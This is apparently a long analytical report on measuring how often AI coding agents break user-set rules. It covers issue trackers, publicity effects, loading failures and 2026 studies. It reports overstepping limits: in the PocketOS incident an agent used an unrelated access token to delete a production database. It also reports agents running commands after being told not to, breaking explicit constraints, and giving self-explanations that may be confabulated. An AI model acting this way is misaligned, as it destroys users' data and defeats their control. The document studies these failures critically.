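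Looking only at severe cases doesn't reliably solve the problem either. In general practice, median under-reporting was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones, so doctors appeared to report serious reactions about four times as often. In hospitals, median under-reporting of serious reactions was still 95%. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, a later review, gives two extreme examples. In Canada, only 4% of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening condition in which the skin detaches, reached the national program over six years. At one Australian center, 71.6% of patients with severe skin reactions to drugs had a report on file. The Canadian figure covers a whole country and the Australian figure a single center, where staff may have been unusually diligent, but the reporting rates for these similar conditions differed by a factor of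 18.

There seems to be no comparable measurement for coding agents. Researchers could make one by finding violations in a large set of session logs and checking how many of the affected users had posted about them. Until someone does, any reporting rate applied to GitHub issues is a guess, and the medical studies suggest that it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

The FDA gets closer to measuring rates by using different data. *Understanding CDER's Postmarket Safety Surveillance Programs and Public Data* explains that the agency's Sentinel System draws on insurance claims and health records covering more than 300 million people. Those records include patients who took a drug and had no trouble. When a population is too large to examine in full, valid conclusions about it require probability sampling, in which chance decides who is included, according to a National Academies review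 of a NASA survey of pilots. Issue trackers don't meet that requirement because users choose whether to post.

### What voluntary reports are good for

Despite these warnings, the FDA and NASA keep collecting reports, because a report can reveal a danger that nobody was looking for. The FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* describes how staff search the reports for potential signals of serious risk and publish a list every quarter. Being on the list means only that the agency is investigating. The investigation may end with no action, a new warning on the label or, rarely, the withdrawal of the drug. Gerald Dal Pan, who directs the FDA's drug surveillance office, says that a new safety concern depends on evidence suggesting that the drug caused the harm, not on the absolute number of reports.

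NASA had sent out 7,436 safety alerts by the end of 2023, about one for every 280 reports. Some led to corrections that didn't require anyone to know how many pilots had been confused. After one alert, the FAA found that two of its charts disagreed about which way planes should circle while waiting near a navigation beacon called Gipper, and it arranged to correct them. After another, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge a painted "X" that pilots could miss in bad weather.

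Al Hasan and Biswas place their study in this tradition, and the comparison is fair with respect to the reports themselves. People using issue trackers can diagnose problems very precisely. In the case azkore describes, users worked out that Claude Code kept losing the names they gave to sessions because the menu of past sessions read only the last part of each session's file, and after a few more exchanges the name was no longer in that part.

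But a reporting system finds hazards only if someone follows up on the reports. At NASA, two analysts screen every report within five working days, and an analyst may call the person who sent it. azkore found at least 12 issues about the lost session names and no comment on any of them from known Anthropic staff, though the company may have discussed them internally. Other users can still learn from a report that the company ignores. Anyone who reads issue #8549 has a reason to run `git diff` themselves the next time an agent says it has reverted a file, however common or rare such false claims are.

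## What spreads online, and what companies stand to gain or lose

Most people never browse an issue tracker, so they learn that coding agents break rules from the few reports that spread widely. Those reports often change in the retelling. Publicity about one case can also prompt users to report others. The companies that make the agents can gain or lose from these reports, and they run the trackers and forums that hold much of the evidence.

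### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, Cursor's coding agent, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to run their bookings. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident the next day in a long post on X titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

According to Crane, the agent was working in staging, a test version of the service, when it ran into a mismatch in login credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send a single delete command, which Railway's system carried out without asking for confirmation. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could delete volumes. The volume held the production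 data, and Crane's newest recoverable backup was three months old.

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's blog, Abdelwahab prints the same command and confirms that the agent found the token on the user's machine. Crane believed that the deletion had destroyed the backups, but Abdelwahab says that it made them look unavailable, that Railway also keeps separate copies offsite, and that the customer now has all its data back.

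Crane blames Railway for much of the damage, so the fact that he and Railway agree about the deletion is good evidence that it happened as described. The evidence about which rules the agent broke is much weaker, because it comes mainly from the agent's own explanation, which Crane asked it to give.

In its answer, which Crane published verbatim, the agent wrote "I violated every principle I was given" and quoted two rules. One, in capitals and with an expletive, was never to guess. The other prohibited "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly asked for them. Git tracks changes to code, and a request to Railway to delete a volume is not a git command. The agent broke the spirit of that rule but not its wording, and got around the difference by arguing that deleting a database is far worse than the commands the rule named. The rule against guessing is so broad that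 almost any mistake would break it. Crane says the rules the agent cited are consistent with Cursor's documented instructions and PocketOS's own, but the post includes neither the instruction file nor the session log.

If the quotations are accurate, they suggest that the rules had reached the model, but they don't explain why it acted as it did. A commenter in the Hacker News thread *An AI agent deleted our production database. The agent's confession is below* thought that asking an agent "why did you do that" reflects a misunderstanding. The Verge, in *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"*, advised caution about the details because the chatbot had supplied some of them. Less famous reports have the same weakness. In *Cursor ignores project rules*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user concluded that the agent had ignored a rule because it said so when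 asked, and apologized. Models readily apologize when accused, so the answer might have been similar even if the agent had followed the rule.

Other outlets soon repeated the story but changed details. Crane had written that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still had not given a clear answer about recovery. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported this as a 30-hour outage. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, lists the same outage and significant data loss in its AI-generated summary. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* says the agent deleted the production code, and it quotes the line about violating every principle but leaves out the rule on git commands. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes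 Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) dates the deletion to "Friday, April 25", which was a Saturday, and says the original post had 4.5 million views.

Someone searching for evidence that agents break rules could easily find a dozen pages about PocketOS, all describing the same incident and mostly based on one post. AI Incident Database's *PocketOS Production Database Was Reportedly Deleted by Cursor AI Agent* (2026) properly files three press reports under a single incident number.

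### Stimulated reporting

Crane ended the post by asking reporters, and other Cursor and Railway customers with similar experiences, to get in touch. He had already listed several older incidents involving Cursor, including one from December 2025 in which an agent ran commands after the user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING." An appeal like this can lead to many more reports even if agents break rules no more often than before.

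Stimulated reporting is a rise in reports caused by publicity, without a rise in the underlying events. Suppose agents break rules 100,000 times a week and users normally report one violation in 10,000, so the trackers receive ten reports a week. If a famous case leads users to report one violation in 2,000, the trackers will receive 50 reports a week, a fivefold increase, even though the agents' behavior hasn't changed.

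Publicity can affect most of the steps between a violation and a report. A developer who has read about PocketOS may check the agent's changes more carefully, and may blame the agent for something they would previously have blamed on their own wording. They may also remember an incident from February and post about it in April, which makes the post's date misleading.

Publicity can also reduce the number of reports. A user who finds a popular thread about their problem may add a thumbs-up instead of opening an issue. Companies also respond to publicity by changing their products. After the PocketOS incident, Railway made deletions through its API reversible for 48 hours, according to Abdelwahab. An agent could now send the same command and do far less damage, and the user would have less reason to post about it.

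Dating each case by when it happened rather than when someone posted it would remove some of the distortion. A researcher could also compare complaints about broken rules with complaints about something the publicity didn't mention, such as crashes. If both rise together, the cause is more likely to be an increase in users. If only the complaints about broken rules rise, the agents may still have become worse, because a real fault also attracts publicity.

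Complaints from late April 2026 would be particularly hard to interpret. On the day of the PocketOS deletion, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that two months of complaints about Claude Code were "grounded in real problems", as Anthropic had just acknowledged. Any jump in complaints about Claude that week could reflect those problems, the news about them, Crane's post or some mixture.

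### How a guess becomes a statistic

A widely shared number can have even less evidence behind it than a widely shared story. NineTwoThree's *Your CLAUDE.md Is a Wish List, Not a Contract* (2026), a consultancy's blog post, mentions one developer's estimate that .cursorrules files, an older format for Cursor's rules, "work about 20-25% of the time". The estimate appears a few lines below figures from academic benchmarks.

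The estimate seems to come from *Issues with .cursorrules Not Being Consistently Followed*, a very short thread on Cursor's forum. Its author wrote that, in their opinion, .cursorrules "isn't helping much—maybe only 20-25%", because the agent seemed to forget the rules later in a conversation. The author hadn't counted anything and didn't name the model or any rule. The percentage could refer to how often the agent obeyed, but it could equally mean that the file made the results a little better. NineTwoThree added "of the time", which allows only the first reading.

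Someone who wanted a more reassuring number could have quoted one from another thread on the same forum, *Cursor Does Not Respect Rules*. A user there has a rule that the agent must check its work in a browser, and guesses that Claude follows it about 80% of the time while other models ignore it completely. This figure isn't based on a count either.

The person who started that thread suggested a better method, which was to give Cursor ten prompts that each clearly show whether it followed a rule. Nobody in the thread posted results from such a test. Ten trials would also leave a lot of uncertainty. An agent that breaks the rule 26% of the time would have about a 5% chance (0.74¹⁰) of getting through ten independent trials without a violation, so a perfect score couldn't rule out a violation rate of about a quarter.

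NineTwoThree also says that issue #668 on Claude Code's tracker contains an estimate that half of all token usage goes on asking Claude again to follow its instructions. An individual user can see only their own tokens, so the estimate can't cover usage by all users, though a reader might assume it does. It was also old when the blog repeated it. GitHub numbers issues in order, so #668 came before issue #8549, from September 2025, and concerned earlier models.

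Even an accurate figure for the share of tokens used on reminders would be weak evidence of the violation rate. Because the harness resends the whole conversation each time, a five-word reminder near the end of a long session can use as many tokens as the work before it. The same handful of reminders might account for half of a user's tokens in long sessions but very few in short ones.

The two estimates also appear in Tech Trenches' *Your CLAUDE.md Is a Wish List, Not a Contract*, a newsletter with almost the same text as the blog post, so a reader who finds both might think that two publications had confirmed the figures. The author reports supervising agents across "thousands of sessions" and still catching violations every week. Counting the violations in a random sample of those sessions would have given a real rate, at least for one developer. NineTwoThree, a consultancy that benefits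 more from an alarming number than from a careful one, ends its version by offering a free strategy toolkit to companies that want to know what supervising AI costs them.

Aggregators can turn a single complaint into news with no human effort. gentic.news' *Claude Code's Auto-Close Policy* (2026) is an AI-generated article about issue #30407, in which a user complained that a bot was closing their reports without oversight. The article is labeled "Widely Reported", although the issue had attracted little engagement and a note at the bottom of the article lists only one verified source.

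### What the companies control

Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor can see far more of what their agents do than readers of the trackers can. They know roughly how many sessions their customers run, the denominator missing from public reports. They can also see some of the evidence behind individual complaints. For example, when a Cursor user posts a Request ID, staff can use it to find an exchange that other readers of the thread can't see. A company has an obvious reason to publish its violation rate only if the rate is flattering, so the credibility of a published rate depends on how well the company explains its counting.

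The companies also decide what happens to reports on their own trackers. Anthropic uses a script that labels open Claude Code issues stale after a set number of days without activity, unless they are locked, assigned to someone or have at least ten thumbs-up. If no person comments within the same number of days after that, the script closes the issue as "not planned" and invites the author to open a new one. gentic.news gives the period as 14 days, so an abandoned issue would close after about 28 days, which is near the median delay that Haque found for automated closures.

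The script marks every issue it closes as "not planned", so the label alone doesn't show that anyone decided against a fix. An earlier version closed issues even when users had replied to the warning. In early 2026 Anthropic fixed this and extended the exemption for issues with ten thumbs-up from feature requests to all types. Counts of open complaints from before and after these changes therefore aren't comparable.

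OpenAI also automates part of the work on Codex's tracker, where one program checks each new issue for duplicates and another labels it. But only people closed Codex issues in Haque's sample, and they marked 66.7% of the closed reports as completed, compared with 11.3% for Claude Code. Much of the gap could reflect Anthropic's script, which never marks anything as completed, so these figures don't show that OpenAI fixes six times as large a share of its problems.

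These practices also affect research based on the trackers. *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* started from closed bug reports, which made up 49% of all Codex issues, 24% of Claude Code's and 8% of Gemini CLI's. Differences that large probably reflect how each company labels and closes issues more than how many bugs its tool has. The study then removed reports that came from user misuse or configuration errors. That makes sense for crashes, but when a user says an agent ignored a rule, the dispute is often about whether the user or the agent was at fault.

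Automatic closing doesn't require a bad motive, since maintainers of busy projects have long used it, even when they had no AI agent to defend. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) describes an end-of-year clean-up in which people and bots closed 5,951 issues in one month on the tracker of VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. The maintainers of Next.js, a framework for building websites, tried closing issues after long inactivity but found that inactivity was a poor guide to whether a problem still mattered. According to Next.js' *How we closed 1500 GitHub issues*, a neglected issue may be out of date, or it may be a real bug that nobody has looked at again.

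Cursor's forum also closes threads automatically, 22 days after the last reply in one of the threads above and 30 days in the other. People can still read a closed thread but can't reply to it, so a user with the same problem a month later has to start a new one. The forum therefore accumulates threads about ignored rules even if the number of affected users stays the same.

### Who gets the blame

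When an agent breaks a rule, its maker can blame the user's instruction file. Someone answering a complaint in *Cursor isn't strictly enforcing the rules* suggests that "No backup solutions allowed" may be too unclear for the model, and offers a more direct wording. The advice is reasonable, because a person might also wonder whether "backup solutions" meant copies of data or alternative methods. It is also convenient for the company, because the user can fix the problem without any change to the product.

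Sometimes the company's own software wrote the faulty instructions. In *Cursor Does Not Respect Rules*, one reply calls a rule in the user's screenshot "extremely weak" and recommends stronger wording. The user answers that the rule was a memory Cursor had generated by itself. Claude Code can also write instruction files, with its /init command, and Zarzycki found that command's standard opening line in 11.5% of the instruction sets in his census, so Anthropic can't blame users for all the shortcomings of those files.

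Cursor can also blame the model, since it offers models from several companies. In *Cursor ignoring .cursorrules*, a reply attributes the behavior to Claude Sonnet and suggests trying the same rules with Opus 4.5. This is a sensible test because it would help show whether the model or Cursor is at fault, but Opus costs more. The user objects to paying extra to debug Cursor's product and says other models have done the same thing.

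Staff sometimes admit that agents ignore rules. A reply in *Why does Cursor ignore rules?* calls inconsistent rule-following "a known issue" that occurs even when the rules are clearly formatted. Cursor gains little from this admission except its users' trust. The companies also have a strong commercial reason to make their agents more obedient, because they compete for users who can switch tools quickly. Hiding every failure would make the failures harder to fix, and Anthropic has published detailed accounts of some of its own faults.

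The people who complain have interests too. When Crane posted, PocketOS's customers were struggling to serve people at the rental counter, and the company had contacted lawyers. In its reply, Railway explained what went wrong and then recommended several of its own products for use with agents. These interests help explain why each company puts so much of the responsibility on others, though they don't make either account false.

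### The AGENTS.md dispute

In August 2026, Claude Code read instruction files named CLAUDE.md but not those named AGENTS.md. On 25 August, Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, posted on X that he might ban Claude Code at the company until it supported AGENTS.md. Thousands of developers share Shopify's codebase, and *Shopify CEO Tobi Lütke says he may ban Claude Code* (Drecksler, 2026) reports that some folders always ended up with only one of the two files. Shopify had built automation to deal with this, which Lütke called "a stupid complexity tax".

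Anthropic had already closed a request for AGENTS.md support as not planned. The request probably had ten thumbs-up, in which case the script would not have closed it and a person must have. But according to Techgres' *Models are rented memory is capital*, Anthropic told Lütke the day he posted that support was coming. Claude Code began reading AGENTS.md on 18 September, 24 days after the post.

Anthropic had good reason to change its mind even without Lütke's threat, because projects were already abandoning its format. Zarzycki found that 73.7% of the projects that adopted instruction files between January and August 2025 started with CLAUDE.md. Since May 2026 the figure had been 17.1%. The earlier refusal and the quick reply are consistent with one executive's threat achieving what ordinary users could not. But the same-day promise may also mean that work on the feature had begun before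 Lütke posted, which nobody outside Anthropic can check.

The dispute affects the count because many complaints that Claude Code "ignored" AGENTS.md were accurate but weren't evidence of disobedience. Of the 6,006 projects with instruction files in Zarzycki's October census, 2,566 had only an AGENTS.md. Before the change, Claude Code would not have loaded those files by default, so the model would not have seen the project's rules. Complaints of this kind should have become rarer after 18 September even if the model followed rules no better than it had in August.

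## Whether a report shows a model ignoring a rule or a rule that never reached it

Maintainers and vendors tend to suspect the harness or the instruction file before they suspect the model. Anthropic's *Debug your configuration*, a troubleshooting guide for Claude Code, says that when Claude ignores an instruction, the cause is usually that the file didn't load, loaded from an unexpected place or was overridden by another file. If the file did load, the guide says the likely problem is how the user wrote the instruction.

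Checking in that order makes sense because a missing file fully explains a broken rule, the check takes seconds, and rewording a rule can't help if the rule isn't in the prompt. But Anthropic gives no figures for "usually", and the steps never lead a user to conclude that the model received a clear rule and broke it. The closest the guide comes to that possibility is in its advice on permissions and hooks.

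### Five causes of the same complaint

A user who writes "it ignored my rules" could be describing any of these situations:

| Cause | What happened | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Not loaded | The harness never put the rule in the prompt | A copy of the prompt, or a reliable list of loaded files, without the rule |
| Cut or dropped | The harness left out the end of a long file, or lost the rule when it shortened a long session | A warning in the harness's log, or a summary in the session log shortly before the act |
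| Conflict | Another instruction in the prompt called for something incompatible | The full prompt, including the company's own instructions |
| Vague rule | The agent's act fits a reasonable reading of the rule | The exact wording, next to what the agent did |
| Clear rule broken | The model had the rule, nothing contradicted it, and the agent broke it | Everything above, plus the edit or command that broke the rule |

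An agent's act doesn't count as a rule violation if the rule never loaded, if the harness dropped the rule before the agent acted, or if the rule was vague and the act fits a reasonable reading of it. Cases with conflicting instructions are harder to classify. The agent may really have broken the user's rule, but a model given two incompatible instructions has to break one of them.

### Files that didn't load

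Several threads on Cursor's forum describe loading failures. In *AGENTS.md is ignored*, a user of Cursor 2.1.26 says that new chats load the AGENTS.md at the top of the project only at random, and that having the file open in a tab sometimes helps. A staff member replies that this looks like an unpredictable failure and links it to an existing investigation. The staff member also asks for the exact spelling of the file name, the folder structure, a screenshot, developer logs and two Request IDs, one from a chat that loaded the file and one from a chat that didn't. The Request IDs are probably the most useful, since they let staff compare a successful and a failed exchange from the same project.

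*AGENTS.md not read in worktree agents* (2026) isolates the fault with an AGENTS.md file that tells the agent to greet the user in a quirky way. This is a good test because a model is unlikely to produce a strange greeting by accident and has little reason to leave it out. The post reports that agents in the main copy of the repository always read the file, but an agent in a worktree didn't unless a separate Cursor rule told it to. A worktree is a second working copy, where an agent can make changes without touching the developer's own files. If the model was the same in both places, the difference must come from how Cursor prepared the prompt. Staff answered that they were already tracking the bug.

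Users can't always rely on the harness to show which files it loaded. *AGENTS.md not always loaded* reports that Cursor 2.6.12 on Windows sometimes failed to load AGENTS.md when the user opened a project through a saved workspace, even though Cursor's settings page listed the file. It recommends asking the agent to name the rules in its prompt without opening any files. Codex has had the opposite fault. One user's status screen listed no AGENTS.md, although the file was in the right folder and the agent appeared to be following it. A user who trusted that screen would have blamed a loading failure that probably hadn't happened. OpenAI recommends checking Codex's log files after the session to see which files it loaded.

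Claude Code can delegate work to subagents, which are separate agents with their own prompts. Two built-in subagents, Explore and Plan, start without CLAUDE.md by design, so a project rule in that file reaches them only if the user restates it when delegating the task.

The Cursor threads cover versions 2.1 to 2.6, so loading failures weren't confined to one release. Nobody seems to have counted what share of complaints about ignored rules are due to these failures.

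### Rules that were cut or lost during a session

An instruction file can also load only in part. Under *read all AGENTS.md up to git root (#2532)*, a change to Codex's source code, the harness keeps as much of the file as fits in the remaining size budget and discards the rest. It records this in a log that most users have no reason to open. Someone with an oversized file might see the agent follow the rules at the top and break the ones at the bottom, and conclude that the model chose which rules to follow.

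When Claude Code summarizes the conversation partway through a long session, instruction files in a subfolder drop out of the prompt until the agent next works in that subfolder, according to Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code*. A subfolder's rules mostly concern the files inside it, which limits the harm, but a user who keeps a general rule there could lose it without noticing.

The harness can also contribute to a violation when the rule is still in the prompt. Willison quotes Anthropic's account of a Claude Code bug that began on 26 March 2026. When a user resumed a session that had been idle for over an hour, the harness was supposed to clear the model's older thinking once. Instead, it cleared the thinking on every turn after that, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive. Nothing in the account suggests that CLAUDE.md was missing. A rule broken in one of those sessions would therefore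 count as a violation, but the harness would be responsible for much of it.

### Conflicts with instructions the user didn't write

The issue in which chrispicht complained about parallel agents describes a second broken rule. The user's CLAUDE.md required plan files to go in docs/plans/ inside the repository and specifically prohibited ~/.claude/plans/. But when the session entered plan mode, Claude Code's own instructions gave the model a path in the prohibited folder, and the agent wrote the plan there.

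This is unusually good evidence about a cause, because the issue identifies both instructions and the file ended up exactly where one of them specified. The behavior counts as a rule violation because the rule had reached the model, but it doesn't show a model carelessly forgetting its instructions. Anthropic could probably prevent the violation by changing a line of the plan-mode prompt. chrispicht also blames built-in defaults for the parallel agents, but that explanation has less support because the issue doesn't quote any built-in instruction to launch several agents without asking.

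In Claude Code, Anthropic also adds its own text around the instruction file, telling the model that the contents of CLAUDE.md "may or may not be relevant to your tasks" and that it shouldn't respond to them unless they are highly relevant. Delgado reports in *Hooks and the wrapper-authority problem* that issue #22309 on Claude Code's tracker is a complaint about this text. A bot closed the issue as a duplicate in February 2026, and nobody from Anthropic had commented.

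Users can see this note with a logging proxy, a program that records what Claude Code sends to Anthropic's servers. HumanLayer's *Writing a good CLAUDE.md* suggests using one and quotes the same wording. HumanLayer treats the note as a reason that Claude often ignores the file. The note plausibly makes some violations more likely, but confirming that would require running the same tasks with and without it. The note also has a sensible purpose, because a rule about database migrations is irrelevant when the user wants a button moved.

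Most users never look at the whole prompt, so they have to guess about conflicts in it. In *Cursor System Prompt conflicts with user System Prompt*, a user says their rules had always worked until they began to clash with Cursor's built-in instructions on formatting and other matters. The user assumes that Cursor ranks its own instructions higher. A reply treats the problem as one of wording and recommends more assertive rules and shorter sessions. The thread doesn't contain enough evidence to tell who is right.

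Reports of this kind can also go out of date quickly. In July 2026, Anthropic announced in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* that it had removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its more advanced models. A user's rules now have fewer built-in instructions to conflict with, so complaints from early 2026 may not describe what happens now.

### Whether badly written files are to blame

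Anthropic advises users to keep instruction files specific, consistent and short. For example, it recommends "Use 2-space indentation" instead of "Format code properly". Its support site suggests keeping the files under roughly 200 lines.

The advice about vague rules is hard to dispute, since nobody can be sure whether an agent has formatted code "properly". But Zarzycki found few vague rules, so vague wording can explain a large share of the complaints only if vague rules attract far more complaints than clear ones.

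In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) tested the advice about length and conflict in 1,650 Claude Code sessions, most of which used Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a template for building websites. The instruction file told the agent to begin every function (a self-contained block of code that does one job) it wrote or changed with the comment `// @tracked`, and a script checked each function for it. In sessions without an instruction file, none of the 1,669 functions had the comment, so its appearance anywhere in a session is strong evidence that the rule had reached the model.

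McMillan varied four features of the files, with 50 sessions for each version, divided equally among five coding tasks:

| Feature | Versions | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Length of CLAUDE.md | 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Position of the rule | Top, a quarter down, middle, three quarters down, bottom | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| Number of files | CLAUDE.md alone, with AGENTS.md, with AGENTS.md and two files in subfolders | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
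| Contradictory rule in AGENTS.md | Absent, present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

None of these features had a statistically detectable effect. For length and conflict, McMillan calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses account for the data. They favored no effect by about 10 to 1 for length and 19 to 1 for conflict. The evidence against an effect is weaker for position and number of files, where effects of up to about six percentage points remain possible.

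The result on conflict is surprising. If Claude had chosen between the two rules at random, as Anthropic warns it may, `// @tracked` should have appeared about half as often, in roughly 32% of functions. However, the contradictory rule prohibited ordinary comments inside functions and didn't refer to `// @tracked`, so a more direct contradiction might have had more effect.

Compliance depended much more on the task than on the file. The agent included the comment in 84.4% of functions when it built a button component, but in only 45.1% when it reorganized an existing sidebar. The odds of compliance also fell by an average of 5.6% with each additional function the agent wrote. If compliance starts at 67% (odds of 2 to 1), ten more functions at that rate would lower it to about 53%.

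McMillan had not planned to test for this decline and noticed it while analyzing the data. The decline is an average, and results varied widely by task and file type. On a login task, compliance did not decline steadily. On a task to build an analytics dashboard, compliance in component files fell from 98% in the first three functions to 14% from the sixteenth onward, while compliance in page and layout files stayed high throughout.

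These results are evidence against the view that broken rules come mainly from bad files. The rule took one line and required almost no judgment, yet the agent left the comment off more than a third of the functions across the main experiment. McMillan says some early omissions may have been loading failures. But in the sessions with at least one omission, 55% of the later functions still had the comment, so the model clearly had the rule in many of those sessions. In a set of 112 sessions, some of which may overlap with these, the agent explicitly acknowledged the rule, yet 28% of the functions lacked the comment.

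Claude Code presumably added its relevance note to McMillan's instruction files too. If so, the note doesn't make Claude ignore a file entirely, since the agent followed the rule most of the time.

The experiment doesn't rule out that users are partly responsible. McMillan never varied the wording of the rule, tested no file longer than 500 lines, and used a rule about a harmless comment rather than something like a ban on deleting data. All the models tested predate the Claude 5 generation.

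Shortening a file might also help because it leaves fewer rules to break, even if length has no effect on any single rule. Suppose an agent follows each rule 95% of the time, independently of the others. It would break none of the rules in about 60% of tasks with 10 applicable rules, but in only about 8% of tasks with 50. A user who deletes most of the file would see far fewer violations, although the agent would be no better at following the rules that remain.

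### Why the agent's own explanation isn't enough

When an agent breaks a rule, users often ask it why and include the answer in their report. In *Replit agent has a serious flaw in over-riding instructions*, a user of Replit, an online service for building software, had told the agent to discuss some changes without altering any code. The agent broke that instruction, and its explanation cited automated reminders to work independently, which Replit supposedly inserts into the conversation. The user had never seen such a reminder and wondered whether the agent had hallucinated it.

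The agent may have been right, because harnesses add text that users don't see, or it may have made the reminders up. Replit's staff could check the prompt, but a reader of the thread can't.

Other explanations that agents give are harder to check, even with the prompt. In *Strongly misaligned priorities in Claude make it violate rules*, the agent attributed its behavior to "competing priority systems". Claude told another user that it was "lazy to think". When asked why it broke a rule, a language model produces text that fits the conversation, and it can write a convincing explanation from the rule, the act and the user's accusation alone. It may also be able to reread some of its earlier written reasoning, but it has no record of the computation that led to the act.

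An agent's explanation for breaking a rule can still suggest an experiment. If the agent attributes the failure to a hidden reminder, someone with access to the harness can remove the reminder and repeat the task several times. Asking the agent which rules are in its prompt is more useful than asking why it broke one. If it recites a distinctive rule word for word without having opened the file, the rule must have reached it somehow. If it can't recite the rule, that is weaker evidence that the rule never arrived, because the model may have answered badly.

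### What session logs can settle

Even researchers with session logs often can't identify the cause. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 20,574 real sessions for episodes in which something had gone wrong and the developer had objected or corrected the agent. It found 16,118. The model then assigned causes to the episodes, but couldn't determine one for 26.85% of them. It attributed 36.49%, the largest group, to a failure to follow a clearly received instruction, and 15.36% to ambiguous or incomplete instructions. These figures cover every kind of breakdown, including faulty code. Among episodes in which the agent violated an explicit constraint, the model attributed 73.68% to a failure to follow a clear instruction.

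This supports the view that models often break clear rules they have received, but 36.49% isn't a precise measurement. The model that assigned the labels used this one when an instruction was clear and the log showed no more specific cause, such as lost context. A conflict with built-in instructions that don't appear in the log could therefore get the same label. The cause labels matched the human experts' agreed answer in 72% of a sample of 100 episodes, and the two experts had initially agreed with each other on only 65%.

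The study is also weaker evidence about instruction files than about instructions in the chat. Tang and colleagues filtered out claims that depended on project files whose contents weren't in the evidence, because the agent might have been following those files correctly. That makes the remaining episodes more reliable, but it probably removed many complaints about rules in CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, so we can't tell from the study how many of those complaints were loading failures.

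### What a report needs to include

For a reader to count a public report as a rule violation with reasonable confidence, it should include:

- the exact wording of the rule, along with any other instructions that applied to the same act
- evidence that the rule was in the prompt when the agent acted, such as a copy of the prompt
- the session log up to that point
- the edit or command that broke the rule
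- the model and the version of the harness.

A user who can't capture the prompt could add a harmless, distinctive rule to the same file, such as a quirky greeting. If the agent obeys it, at least part of the file loaded. Placing the test rule at the end of the file also helps detect truncation. For a rule typed into the chat, the log alone is usually enough to show that the rule reached the model.

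Very few public reports meet this standard. One that doesn't may still describe a real violation, so a researcher should record its cause as unknown instead of discarding it or counting it against the model.

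## How often rules are broken where someone counted

Several studies from 2026 have the denominator that issue trackers lack. The researchers started with a set of sessions, commits or test runs and looked for failures, so their data include work that went well. Their figures differ widely, mostly because the studies count different things.

### Sessions in which developers objected

Tang and colleagues drew their 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories. They took 14,789 of the sessions from chat histories that developers had exported with the tool SpecStory and saved in public repositories. The other 5,785 came from logs that developers published through another tool, Entire.io.

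OpenAI's GPT-5.4 searched the sessions for developers' objections and flagged 29,896 episodes, then rejected nearly half of them in a second pass, often because the developer hadn't complained or because the agent might have done the work in a way the log didn't show. Two experts checked 200 of the remaining 16,118 episodes and judged 93% of them genuine.

In 38.33% of the episodes, the agent violated an explicit constraint from the developer, which made this the most common kind of failure. Some agents kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told them not to, and one turned a minimal database change into a full migration. The total comes to about 6,180 violations, or an average of 0.30 per session:

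16,118 × 0.3833 ÷ 20,574 ≈ 0.30

An average of 0.30 violations per session means that at most 30% of sessions contained a violation that GPT-5.4 found. The share could be lower, because one session can contain several. If one session in ten had three violations and the other nine had none, the average would also be 0.30.

Tang and colleagues report how episodes of all kinds cluster, but not the share itself. After a session with at least one episode, the next session in the same repository also contained one 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% after a session with none. If those probabilities held steady, about 41% of sessions would contain an episode of some kind (solving p = 0.519p + 0.336(1 − p)), and only some of those sessions would involve a broken constraint.

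The average isn't a violation rate either, because nobody counted how often a constraint applied. A developer who gives the agent forty instructions and objects once adds as much to the total as one who gives a single instruction and objects when the agent breaks it. The total also leaves out violations that developers didn't notice or fixed by hand without comment.

The figure also covers constraints that developers typed into the chat, so it doesn't apply to instruction files alone. The label "constraint violation" can also include constraints that the agent was expected to infer. In the paper's example, a developer wanted users to be able to log in without passwords, and the agent changed the settings of a cloud login service in a way that destroyed existing user data. According to the description, the agent should have inferred the constraint once the data loss was visible. The failure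 was serious, but the published excerpt contains no rule that the developer had stated beforehand.

Most episodes were much less serious than this one. In 90.50% of all episodes, including those with no broken constraint, the developer lost only effort or trust. About 8.5% damaged code or systems, and in 11 cases the damage was hard to reverse. These severity labels are the least reliable in the study, matching the experts' agreed answer only 64% of the time. Lasting damage would still be rare even if the labels had a large error.

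### Frequent corrections in mostly successful sessions

The Entire.io sessions come from an early release of a dataset that *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) has since expanded to almost 18,000 sessions. A language model rated each session's success from 0 to 100, and 87.5% of sessions scored at least 50. But in the Claude Code sessions, users pushed back after about 46% of their prompts, or 50.2% if interruptions of the agent are included.

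These results are compatible, because a developer can correct an agent repeatedly and still end up with working code. Pushback also covers much more than broken rules. Baumann and colleagues count a prompt as a correction when the user supplies missing information or suggests another approach, and in those cases the agent may have followed every instruction.

The measured rate depends heavily on the definition, and two papers that cover mostly the same sessions report very different figures. In the early release, users pushed back in 41% of turns. Tang and colleagues found only about 0.05 episodes per user message in their command-line sessions, more than two-thirds of which came from that release. Part of the gap arises because one episode can cover several objections, and the rest is probably due to Tang and colleagues' stricter standard of evidence.

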